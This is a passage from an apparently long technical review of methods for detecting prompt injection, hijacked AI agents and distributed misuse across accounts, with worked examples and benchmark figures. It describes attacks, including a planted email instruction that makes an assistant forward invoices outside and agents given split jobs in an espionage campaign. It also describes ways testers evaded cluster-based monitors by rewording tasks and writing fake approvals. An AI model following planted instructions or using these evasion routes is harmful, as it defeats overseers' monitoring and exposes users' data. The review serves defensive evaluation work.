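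Going by the table, the rules catch about 0.9 more real attacks a day and raise 400 more false alarms. The SVM raises another 400 false alarms but catches twice as many additional attacks, 1.8 a day. An analyst would still have to read more than 200 of its extra alerts, on average, to find one attack.

Tuning would not fix these numbers, even by the authors' estimate. They expect the false-positive rate to settle at 5% to 7% within 30 days, which is still 500 to 700 false alarms a day. They also advise adjusting the thresholds if the rate falls below 5%, because the system might be suppressing too much, but a SOC should want a rate far below that.

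The 11% figure comes from only 200 harmless prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 16%. All 200 came from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge that real companies also handle long legal documents, code and several languages, any of which a model could flag as abnormal if it wasn't trained on them.

### What the test attacks were

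The 900 malicious prompts raise a different doubt. Alshammari and Alsaleh took them from CySecBench, a public collection of 12,662 prompts, and report 180 in each of five groups: direct injection, indirect injection through retrieved documents, encoded attacks, attempts to override the system's instructions, and role-play.

For *CySecBench* (2025), Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos had AI models generate plain requests for help with cyberattacks, sorted by subject into ten categories such as cloud, network and malware attacks. A typical prompt asks how to carry out an SQL injection step by step. They deliberately left out hidden commands and other injection tricks so that researchers could use the prompts to test their own jailbreaking methods. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 such collections, likewise lists ten categories by attack type.

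Alshammari and Alsaleh may have rewritten the prompts to fit their five groups, but they don't describe doing so. They also don't explain how they arranged separate prompts into sessions, though three of their four rules require sessions. Their breakdown of the keyword filter's misses doesn't match the group sizes. They attribute 68% of the 414 misses, or about 282, to role-play and hypothetical framing, but the role-play group had only 180 prompts.

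If the prompts were mostly plain questions about hacking, the study measured how well the system separates those from general instructions. That would be of some use, but it would be weak evidence of how well the system detects injection. At the hypothetical company, the 25 people in security and infrastructure ask questions much like CySecBench's every day, so false alarms would again fall mostly on them.

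### Detecting an attack after the answer

Alshammari and Alsaleh also report that their system cut the attack success rate from 46% to 19%. In all three set-ups, the success rate exactly equals the share of attacks that the system missed (46%, 37% and 19%). They say they judged each answer by whether the model complied with the malicious request, so the two figures should differ, because the model can refuse an attack that the detectors miss. Phi-3 Mini does refuse some attacks, since the refusal rule would not work otherwise. The reported success rates are best read as miss rates.

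An attack can also succeed even if the SVM detects it, because the SVM uses the entropy of the answer, the refusal flag and the full response time, which exist only after the model has answered. The telemetry records interactions without changing what the model returns. By the time the SVM flags a request, the user may already be reading the forbidden answer, or an agent may already have sent the email. The company could hold each answer until the SVM has scored it, but users would then have to wait for the whole answer instead of seeing it appear word by word.

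*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) handles both points more carefully. Its detectors score a prompt from the model's internal computation before the model answers, so a high score could be used to block the prompt. It also counts an attack as successful only if the model visibly does what the attacker asked, and reports detection separately for successful and failed attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also uses the model's internals. It compares a prompt with reference prompts at each layer of the network and flags the prompt if it follows an unusual path. A company that buys access to a commercial model can't see those internals, which is why Alshammari and Alsaleh used only what a gateway can log.

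The study didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. The paper argues that such attackers would struggle because they don't know the training data or the threshold. Its results suggest otherwise, since a request for less punctuation more than halved the entropy of an answer, and making that request requires no knowledge of the detector. An attacker could also ask for a short answer, which would probably reduce the response time. The paper interprets the low-entropy answers as a sign that attackers are "actively studying our defense mechanisms", but this is unlikely because the prompts came from a collection published in January 2025, more than a year before the study.

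Alshammari and Alsaleh also acknowledge that they tested only one small model and did not measure whether two people judging the same answers would agree. Larger models may differ in how often they refuse and how long they take. They recommend starting in shadow mode and recalibrating for each model and application.

### Setting the threshold by the number of alerts

A one-class model can still be useful if the company sets its threshold by the number of alerts its analysts can read. If the SOC has time for 20 anomaly alerts a day and the company handles about 10,000 requests a day, the threshold has to flag about 0.2% of requests. Four weeks of shadow mode produce about 200,000 working-day requests, and 0.2% of them is about 400, which is enough to set the threshold accurately. A test with 200 harmless prompts is too small for this, because a single false alarm is already 0.5% of them.

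Recall at that threshold is unknown and could be far below 81%, as happened with PIGuard when Liu tightened its threshold. The company can estimate its recall by sending known attacks through the assistant from a test account. If recall were 30%, the SOC would get about 23 alerts a day, three of them real attacks, for a precision of 13%. Reviewing them would take an analyst a morning, which is tolerable.

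Lower anomaly scores are still worth keeping. Elastic notes that a successful injection is often invisible until it triggers a malicious action, and suggests looking for its effects in the systems behind the model. If every event is recorded with its anomaly score, a moderately odd request followed by a strange database query can raise an alert that neither would justify alone.

The anomaly model needs retraining whenever its features shift for ordinary reasons. Response time is the most fragile feature, because it rises for everyone when the service is busy, which could make hundreds of innocent requests look suspicious at once. Comparing each response time with others from the same few minutes removes most of that effect. Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest comparing refusal rates, token counts and response times with the baseline every month, treating a lasting shift of more than 10% as a sign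 that the AI model may have changed, and retraining the anomaly model every quarter. A new version of the AI model is a reason to retrain immediately, as it is for the trigger baseline.

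## Spotting a hijacked agent from its tool calls

An agent can move money, delete files or send mail only by calling a tool. If an indirect injection makes it do one of these things for an attacker, the trace will contain a call that the user's request did not need. The attacker can reword the injected text, but stealing invoices still takes a call that sends them somewhere. Tool calls can't reveal an injection that changes only the agent's final answer, for example by putting a false bank account number into a summary.

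### Why cues for people fail

Request volume, like working hours, fails as a signal for agents because one task may take two calls and the next forty. Use of an unfamiliar system is also a weak signal because, as Pogorelec points out, an agent may properly use a system that the person who assigned the task never touches. To assess an action, a security team may need to know what the user asked for, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the task.

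Pogorelec reports a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security, in which nearly half of respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at baselining agents. About two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. That is hard to reconcile with the low ratings for baselining agents, unless many respondents were thinking of service accounts, which run jobs such as nightly backups and behave more predictably than agents. Respondents were rating their own organisations, so the figures measure confidence more than detection.

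Some agents don't run for long enough to have a baseline. One software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. A company can attach the baseline to the agent's role, such as "invoice reader", so that every copy shares one history. To make each copy traceable, the program that starts it has to give it its own credential and record which user and process asked for it.

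### An example trace

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to summarise the morning's three unread emails, and one of them contains a planted instruction to forward invoices to an outside address.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Whom the call serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_unread` | Three messages | User |
| 2 | `read_message` | A meeting note | User |
| 3 | `read_message` | A supplier's message with the planted instruction | User |
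| 4 | `search_mail` for "invoice" | Twelve messages | Attacker |
| 5 | `forward_message` to an outside address | Sent | Attacker |
| 6 | `read_message` | A newsletter | User |

The assistant then writes an ordinary summary, so the employee notices nothing. The run happens during office hours under the employee's own account and has six calls instead of four.

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) call this a partial hijack, because the agent serves the attacker for a step or two and then returns to its task. In a full hijack, every later step serves the attacker. In a delayed one, the agent works normally for a while before acting on the instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to generate 12,536 traces, some showing these patterns, with every step labelled. The collection also has failed attacks, in which the agent refused the instruction, and "hard negatives",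 harmless traces that resemble attacks. A simple detector using features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients found 88% of the full hijacks, but only 23% of the delayed ones and 8% of the partial ones, the type in the mail example.

### Permitted sequences

One method is to learn the normal sequences of tool calls and flag any others. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this from gateway logs, using each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence, without needing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

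The system first sorts the tools into levels by the order in which they appear in normal runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level. It then splits each run into short units that go down one level at a time. In one test scenario, an agent at a clinic looks up a patient's symptoms and then consults the relevant departments. A run that consults orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, so the order of the consultations no longer matters. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics.

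The first check on a new run is whether its units have appeared before, and the second is whether their conditions hold. If the company's assistant only ever summarises mail, the normal runs produce a single unit, "list, then read", and the search at step 4 fails the first check. If employees also use it to forward mail, "list, read, forward" may be a familiar unit. The second check would then have to catch the attack, perhaps through a condition that forwarded mail goes only to company addresses.

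The system caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs of the clinic agent when DeepSeek-V3 wrote and checked the conditions. Liu and colleagues also tried it at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The system caught 132 of the 140 altered sequences.

That agent worked through five fixed stages, which is the ideal case for this method. An office assistant with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, and employees will keep needing legitimate ones that aren't in the logs yet. The design also never discards a learned relationship between tools, so a single hijacked run in the learning data could make an attacker's sequence permanently acceptable. The method suits agents with one narrow job, such as the one that sorted Cline's bug reports.

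### Sequence models

A second method learns from labelled examples of both hijacked and harmless traces. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the AgentDrift traces.

The system writes out each step as text, including the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result, and converts the text into an embedding. It then adds four numbers that describe the email and web addresses in the arguments, in particular whether they fall outside the user's known contacts. The transformer processes all the steps together, so a later step can change how it classifies an earlier one. It outputs the probability that an attacker hijacked the run and labels each step as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection.

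At step 3 of the mail example, the agent is only reading a message, so all four numbers are zero. They change at step 5, when an outside address appears in the arguments. Ideally, the model would label step 3 as the injection point and steps 4 and 5 as hijacked. These labels would be much more useful than a single score for the run, because an analyst would know which message to distrust and which action to investigate.

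On tasks that were not in the training data, DriftNet caught 99.8% of full hijacks, 98.6% of partial ones and 93.2% of delayed ones. It flagged none of the 218 traces in which the agent had resisted an injection. Of the 12 attacks it missed, 11 involved only internal actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder, so the address features gave no signal.

These results are excellent, but the data may be too easy. One language model generated every trace, and none has more than 11 steps. The fictional users and companies also recur, often with the same outcome. Looking up which fictional setting a trace came from classifies 87% of the test traces correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common class. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that DriftNet's text embeddings could pick up on this pattern. It less easily explains the results on step labels,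 because the setting alone doesn't reveal where in a trace the attack begins.

### Session graphs and the text of the calls

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested what information a detector needs. The method represents each session as a graph, with tool calls as points joined by lines. Some lines join consecutive calls, and others join two calls when text from the first call's result reappears in the second call's arguments. In the mail example, a line of the second kind could join steps 4 and 5, because the message numbers returned by the search reappear in the forwarding call. A neural network then combines information from neighbouring points and classifies the whole session.

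Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless sessions score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair an attack with a harmless session, and the attack scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

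The AUROC was 0.64 with only metadata (the tool's name, a hash of its arguments and the length of the result). With embeddings of the arguments and results, it was between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on the type of network. The attacks in the main test mostly changed the content of calls, not which tools the agent used. Likewise, if the assistant in the mail example forwards messages every day, only the recipient's address would look wrong. Metadata alone is therefore a poor basis for catching a hijacked agent, and the company should add these embeddings to what it calculates before deleting the text.

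The graph added little. A network without the graph's lines reached 0.896, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 on embeddings pooled across each session. A company could therefore start with XGBoost, the simpler method, though it would still need labelled attacks to train on. Small changes remain hard to detect. One of the graph networks caught only 37% of the attacks that altered just a tool's input, although the sample was small, with 57 such attacks.

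Zavrak also found that a common way of testing exaggerates accuracy. If researchers split sessions at random, the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, so a detector can learn which tools go with which task instead of what an attack looks like. With metadata, the AUROC was 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 when the test tasks were new, a gap of 26 points. With embeddings, the gap was 10 points.

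### A language model as judge

The methods so far compare a trace with earlier traces, whereas Meta's AlignmentCheck compares it with the user's request. It gives a language model the request, the agent's actions so far and a few worked examples, and the model decides whether the latest action departs from what the user wanted (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). According to Meta's documentation page, *AlignmentCheck*, the tool can catch injections written for one particular application, which are harder to identify than general-purpose jailbreaks.

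In the mail example, summarising unread messages doesn't require a search for invoices, so the judge could flag the search at step 4. If the judge runs while the agent is working, it can stop the agent before any invoice leaves the company. Forwarding mail to a stranger at step 5 departs even more clearly from the request. However, the method depends on a clear request. If the employee had written "deal with my inbox", forwarding invoices might have been part of the job.

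Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ten models on the AgentDojo benchmark. AlignmentCheck cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, so it would have stopped about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have finished. Adding Meta's text filter, PromptGuard 2, lowered attack success to 1.75% and task completion to 42.7%.

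Checking every step is also slow and costly. If each of the company's 10,000 daily requests involved four tool calls, the judge would run 40,000 times a day.

### Published accuracy and rare attacks

The published recall and false-positive rates for these methods look good, but their precision is less impressive if only 2% of sessions contain an attack. The last column of the table gives the precision at that attack rate, calculated from each pair of figures.

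| Method and test data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic agent | 96% | About 3% | 37% |
| DriftNet, AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 58% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost, main test | 93% | 7% | 21% |
| AlignmentCheck, Meta's own test | Over 80% | Under 4% | About 29% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show which method is best, but it suggests that the SOC would get many false alerts even under favourable conditions. Attacks are probably rarer than the assumed 2% of sessions. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, DriftNet's precision would be about 6%.

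*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of all four methods. In the test sets that included harmless samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The evaluations also covered different problems. For example, *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes such as endless loops, not attacks, and used equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces.

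Abbasi and colleagues then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, setting each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, used ten features of the agent's behaviour and a count of the calls to each tool. Its AUROC was fairly high, at 0.879, but its precision at 2% prevalence was 0.076. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would raise about 203 alerts, about 15 of them for real attacks.

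The two figures are compatible because AUROC compares one attack with one harmless session at a time, so it doesn't reflect the 49 harmless sessions for every attack.

Precision depends on the kind of harmless activity as well as the amount. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless traces but 39% of the hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A company whose agents mostly handle security warnings and password resets should expect precision nearer the lower figure.

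### Unfamiliar tools

Companies often add tools to their agents, and a detector trained earlier has no examples of the new ones. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of the tool names from detectors that had learned them. The logistic regression flagged 19% of harmless traces when every tool was familiar and 66% when none was. A sequence model's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

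The main cause was that the training data contained no unknown tools, so the sequence model had never learned to handle its placeholder for them. The researchers fixed most of this by randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training. After that, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid. The model still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless traces, and its AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

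Training with the placeholder doesn't solve the whole problem. Abbasi and colleagues also rebuilt DriftNet's design, because its code was not public, and tested it on kinds of work missing from its training data. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to nearly 11% in web browsing, and its recall fell to 35% in banking. This detector uses text embeddings and has no untrained placeholder, so the change of subject was enough to make its threshold unreliable.

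AlignmentCheck also relies on tool names, but it uses their meaning. Hiding all the names cut its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765 when it ran on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. A company that plans to use such a judge should therefore give its tools descriptive names.

### A detector on new data

Abbasi and colleagues then tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on recorded AgentDojo runs without retraining them. They also ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5, without training either on the benchmarks.

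| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision on AgentDrift at 2% prevalence | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 7.6% | 0.473 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 24% | 0.513 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet design | 0.998 | Over 90% | 0.481 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | No false alarms in 825 traces | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 7.3% | 0.930 |
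| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 5.4% | 0.934 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, including the two that had been almost perfect. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo runs, so attacks there can be detected, and the original detectors had probably learned the quirks of AgentDrift. A detector that only counted words could separate attacks from harmless traces on AgentDrift, partly because the generator used different templates for each category. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training traces and 5% of the attacked ones. The same templates may partly explain DriftNet's near-perfect results. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in nearly every hijacked run and in no benign one.

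More generally, any cue that an attacker can control is an unreliable basis for detection.

AlignmentCheck probably transferred because it compares actions with the request, which is closer to what defines a hijack. In the audit's tests, it didn't receive the tools' results, so it could not have learned to recognise the planted text. However, Meta had tested the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark, so the AUROC of 0.93 may overstate its performance on other data.

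A good ranking still didn't produce usable alerts. Under the tool's standard rule, which flags a run if the judge flags any step, the Llama version caught 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs but also flagged 17% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 0.096. The Claude version caught 88% and flagged only 3.8% of the harmless runs, for a precision of 0.32 at the same hijacking rate. With only 392 harmless runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.59. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless traces, so a stronger model didn't guarantee fewer false alerts.

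The Claude version was better at telling attempted attacks from successful ones. Among 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the attack failed, it flagged 6%, compared with 21% for the Llama version. A failed attack needs no emergency response, but the planted message is still worth removing before another agent reads it, so it makes sense to run a text filter alongside the judge and log the filter's detections.

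### Testing thresholds on local traffic

Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. A company can do this by running the detector in shadow mode on a few weeks of its agents' traces. Nearly all the traces will be harmless, so the share that the detector flags is a good estimate of its false-positive rate. At the two false-positive rates from AgentDojo, the hypothetical company would get about 1,700 false alerts a day from the Llama version and 380 from the Claude version, and either number would overwhelm its SOC.

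Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it can also lose most of the recall, as it did for PIGuard. Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar correction on unfamiliar kinds of work, using 200 unlabelled traces to bring the share of flagged traces back to its earlier level, and the sequence model then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. The company therefore also has to test detection by planting harmless injections in its own agents' data, such as an email that tells the assistant to forward a dummy invoice to an outside mailbox the company controls. The tests should include partial and delayed hijacks, which are harder to detect.

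The shadow run also has to cover about 3,000 sessions without a false alarm to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. A busy general assistant handles that many in a morning, but an agent that handles 20 invoices a day would need more than seven months. For such an agent, a short list of permitted sequences is more practical than a statistical threshold.

For a general assistant, the company can cut alerts by running the judge only on calls that could do serious harm, such as sending data outside, paying someone or deleting files. If 200 of the 10,000 daily requests include such a call, a false-positive rate of 3.8% would produce about eight false alerts a day. The rate could well be higher for these requests, since legitimate payments and outgoing emails look more like attacks than a calendar search does. The company can measure this rate in the same shadow run and repeat the test whenever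 it adds a tool or changes the model behind the agent or the judge.

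## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

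The attackers wrote a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate Claude agents. They told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Security firms do such jobs for clients every day, so each one looked legitimate by itself. Only the attackers' program contained the overall plan and combined the results.

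Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them. The combined activity was much more revealing than any single job. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could do. They also read far more data than they wrote, a sign that they were sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

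Anthropic doesn't say which details tied one account to another. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. That is a reasonable description of the ten-day search for accounts, but most of this happened after the first detection. Anthropic later said it was prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and developing ways to investigate distributed ones.

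### How weak signs add up

Suppose that 30% of attack sessions contain a certain weak sign, such as a network scan, and 3% of harmless sessions do. Seeing the sign makes an attack ten times more likely than before, in terms of odds. For n linked sessions that all show it:

odds of an attack = starting odds × (0.30 / 0.03)ⁿ

If about one group of linked accounts in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, one session with the sign raises the odds of an attack to 1 in 100, which is too low to act on. Two such sessions raise the odds to 1 in 10, and three raise them to about even.

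The formula assumes that harmless sessions show the sign independently of each other. Three engineers on the same security team violate that assumption because they share an employer and all scan networks for work. The link also has to be narrow. If the hypothetical company's 500 employees share one office address, about 15 of them would show the sign by chance, so finding three at that address is not suspicious.

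### Accounts that copy a model

The most detailed public description of linking comes from cases of model copying, which AI companies call distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that it attributes to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

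Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, related network addresses and coordinated timing. It traced request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Prompt content also linked accounts. A single prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

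Banning the accounts did not end the copying, because resellers keep supplying new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a larger campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, and it can require users to verify their identity.

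Resellers also make links between accounts misleading. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so two accounts with the same operator may serve unrelated customers. Adding up their suspicious requests would then count several people as one.

Each account may send very few requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests a day per account. Real people wrote these requests, so neither the volume nor the content of one account would look odd. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the cases to argue for US export controls, and its attributions rest on data that outsiders can't examine.

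| Link between accounts | Innocent accounts that share it | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as a phone number or staff record | One person with two accounts | False identities, stolen accounts |
| Payment method | Families, or staff with a company card | Stolen or virtual cards |
| Network address | Everyone in an office | Proxies that use home internet connections |
| Timing | Automated jobs that start on the hour | Random delays |
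| Similar content | Students with the same homework | Rewording, or mixing in other requests |

### One user over many sessions

Sessions are easiest to link when they belong to one account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had a weak model without safeguards split forbidden questions into harmless-looking parts, send the parts to a stronger model and assemble the answers. A standard filter recognised the parts only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60.

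Their defence kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history and had a language model judge them together. Keeping only the latest prompts fails because an attacker can push out the harmful ones by sending harmless ones. Scoring users instead of single prompts raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained on examples of the attack. Attackers who mixed in many harmless questions could still raise the false-positive rate sharply.

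*Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that tracks what a user has obtained instead of what the user asked. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which abilities on a fixed list they provide. The marks accumulate across sessions, so the record can include a login form from one session and code that sends email from another. These could be parts of a phishing site, but an online shop needs them too.

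Giving a model the whole history at once doesn't solve the problem. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared a judge that saw one session with one that read every incoming prompt in order. For both, recall was roughly half as high on attacks visible only across sessions as on attacks diluted by other material. The benchmark appeared in April 2026, as Chu's review of the field ended, and fills part of the gap that Chu found.

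### Clustering requests from every account

None of these methods helps if the attacker opens a new account for each part. Brown and colleagues built such an attack to test a defence against it. A weak model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several copies of a stronger one, GPT-5.2, and described each job as routine engineering. The weak model alone solved none of ten hard hacking exercises, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by directing the stronger copies. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught about 20% of these attacks. At the same setting, it caught nearly all attacks that were split up within a single conversation.

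Their defence handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor, a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** The system computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. **Assign.** It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of similar conversations. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
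4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from, and drops duplicates. A cluster is ready for review when enough of these exceed a minimum score and the highest scores add up to more than a set limit.
5. **Escalate.** A second language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses it. This also happens when a request is highly suspicious by itself but falls short of outright refusal.

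Suppose the limit on the sum of a cluster's five highest scores is 1.5. Five accounts that each send one request scoring 0.35 would reach 1.75 and trigger a review, although a filter that blocks at 0.5 would pass all five. Clustering also reduces computation, because if 100,000 earlier conversations form 1,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 1,000 clusters instead of 100,000 conversations. The designers instructed the second model to treat a pattern that recurs across sessions as stronger evidence than one that repeats within a single session.

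Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
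| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One session | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In one test stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% produces about 400 wrong refusals. Even if the monitor refused all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of its refusals would be mistakes. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the monitor that links accounts would wrongly refuse about 1,170 conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the monitor that sees one session. Linking accounts therefore cuts these errors by about half, but leaves too many for automatic refusal on a service where attacks are much rarer than one conversation in 100. An operator could still send the flagged clusters to analysts.

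About 99% of requests took barely longer than with the ordinary monitor alone, because only the rest had to wait for the second model. The system also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Part of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks, because Brown and colleagues counted a missed attack as running to its end.

The test probably overstates how well the method would work for services with many security professionals. The test's policy prohibited hacking exercises, and a security firm's legitimate work could easily land in the same clusters. The method also needs the parts of an attack to resemble each other, so the three requests in the earlier invoice-fraud example might end up in three different clusters.

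Real traffic wouldn't necessarily give a better test, because any campaigns that went undetected would be unlabelled. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector on simulated usage that included campaigns over several accounts. Its average precision across thresholds was 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels, but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a provider's safety team would have. A provider could easily discard a good detector because it flagged campaigns that its own team had missed.

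### Lessons from two months of attacks

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs.

The testers found that renaming files or rewording a task could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious entries to the second model.

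Some testers wrote text aimed at the second model, such as fake approvals from other safety checks. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the variations that people try while developing one, often from new accounts, collect in the same cluster. The chance of a flag rose as related activity built up in other sessions, but levelled off as a single conversation grew longer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts of an attack can still avoid detection.

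### Judging an attack once its parts are together

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent traces, including split tasks and prompt injections. Each split-task trace contains the whole attack in one conversation, so the results show how well a monitor performs once the parts have been brought together.

A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action reached an AUROC of 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections. When the researchers had it judge the conversation's intent instead, it did no better than chance on injections. Even a monitor given only one message at a time reached 0.90 on split tasks, which suggests that these attacks were less well disguised than the ones Brown and colleagues built.

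The monitors' timing was much worse. For each attack, Pramod and colleagues marked the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. The monitors that judged actions raised their first flag within that period in only 33% to 50% of split tasks, mostly because they had already flagged harmless preparation. On most models, they also flagged 28% to 48% of traces in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. Neither kind of flag is a good reason to interrupt a user, but a system that accumulates evidence can still store both, since a refused request shows what the user wanted.

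### When nothing links the accounts

A careful attacker can use a separate identity, card and address for every account, leaving only the questions as evidence. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated copying campaigns to real chat logs to test what a provider could still detect. The method summarises the subjects each account asks about, compares them with the previous four weeks, and searches for a group of accounts whose subjects have shifted in the same direction.

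Khilar planted 50 copying accounts, each of which sent as many questions as a typical user. When they asked questions from a public dataset, the detector caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately caught almost nothing. When the copiers mixed in ordinary questions, the best version of the detector still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

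However, the copiers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable detector. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 copiers would be 0.05% of the total.

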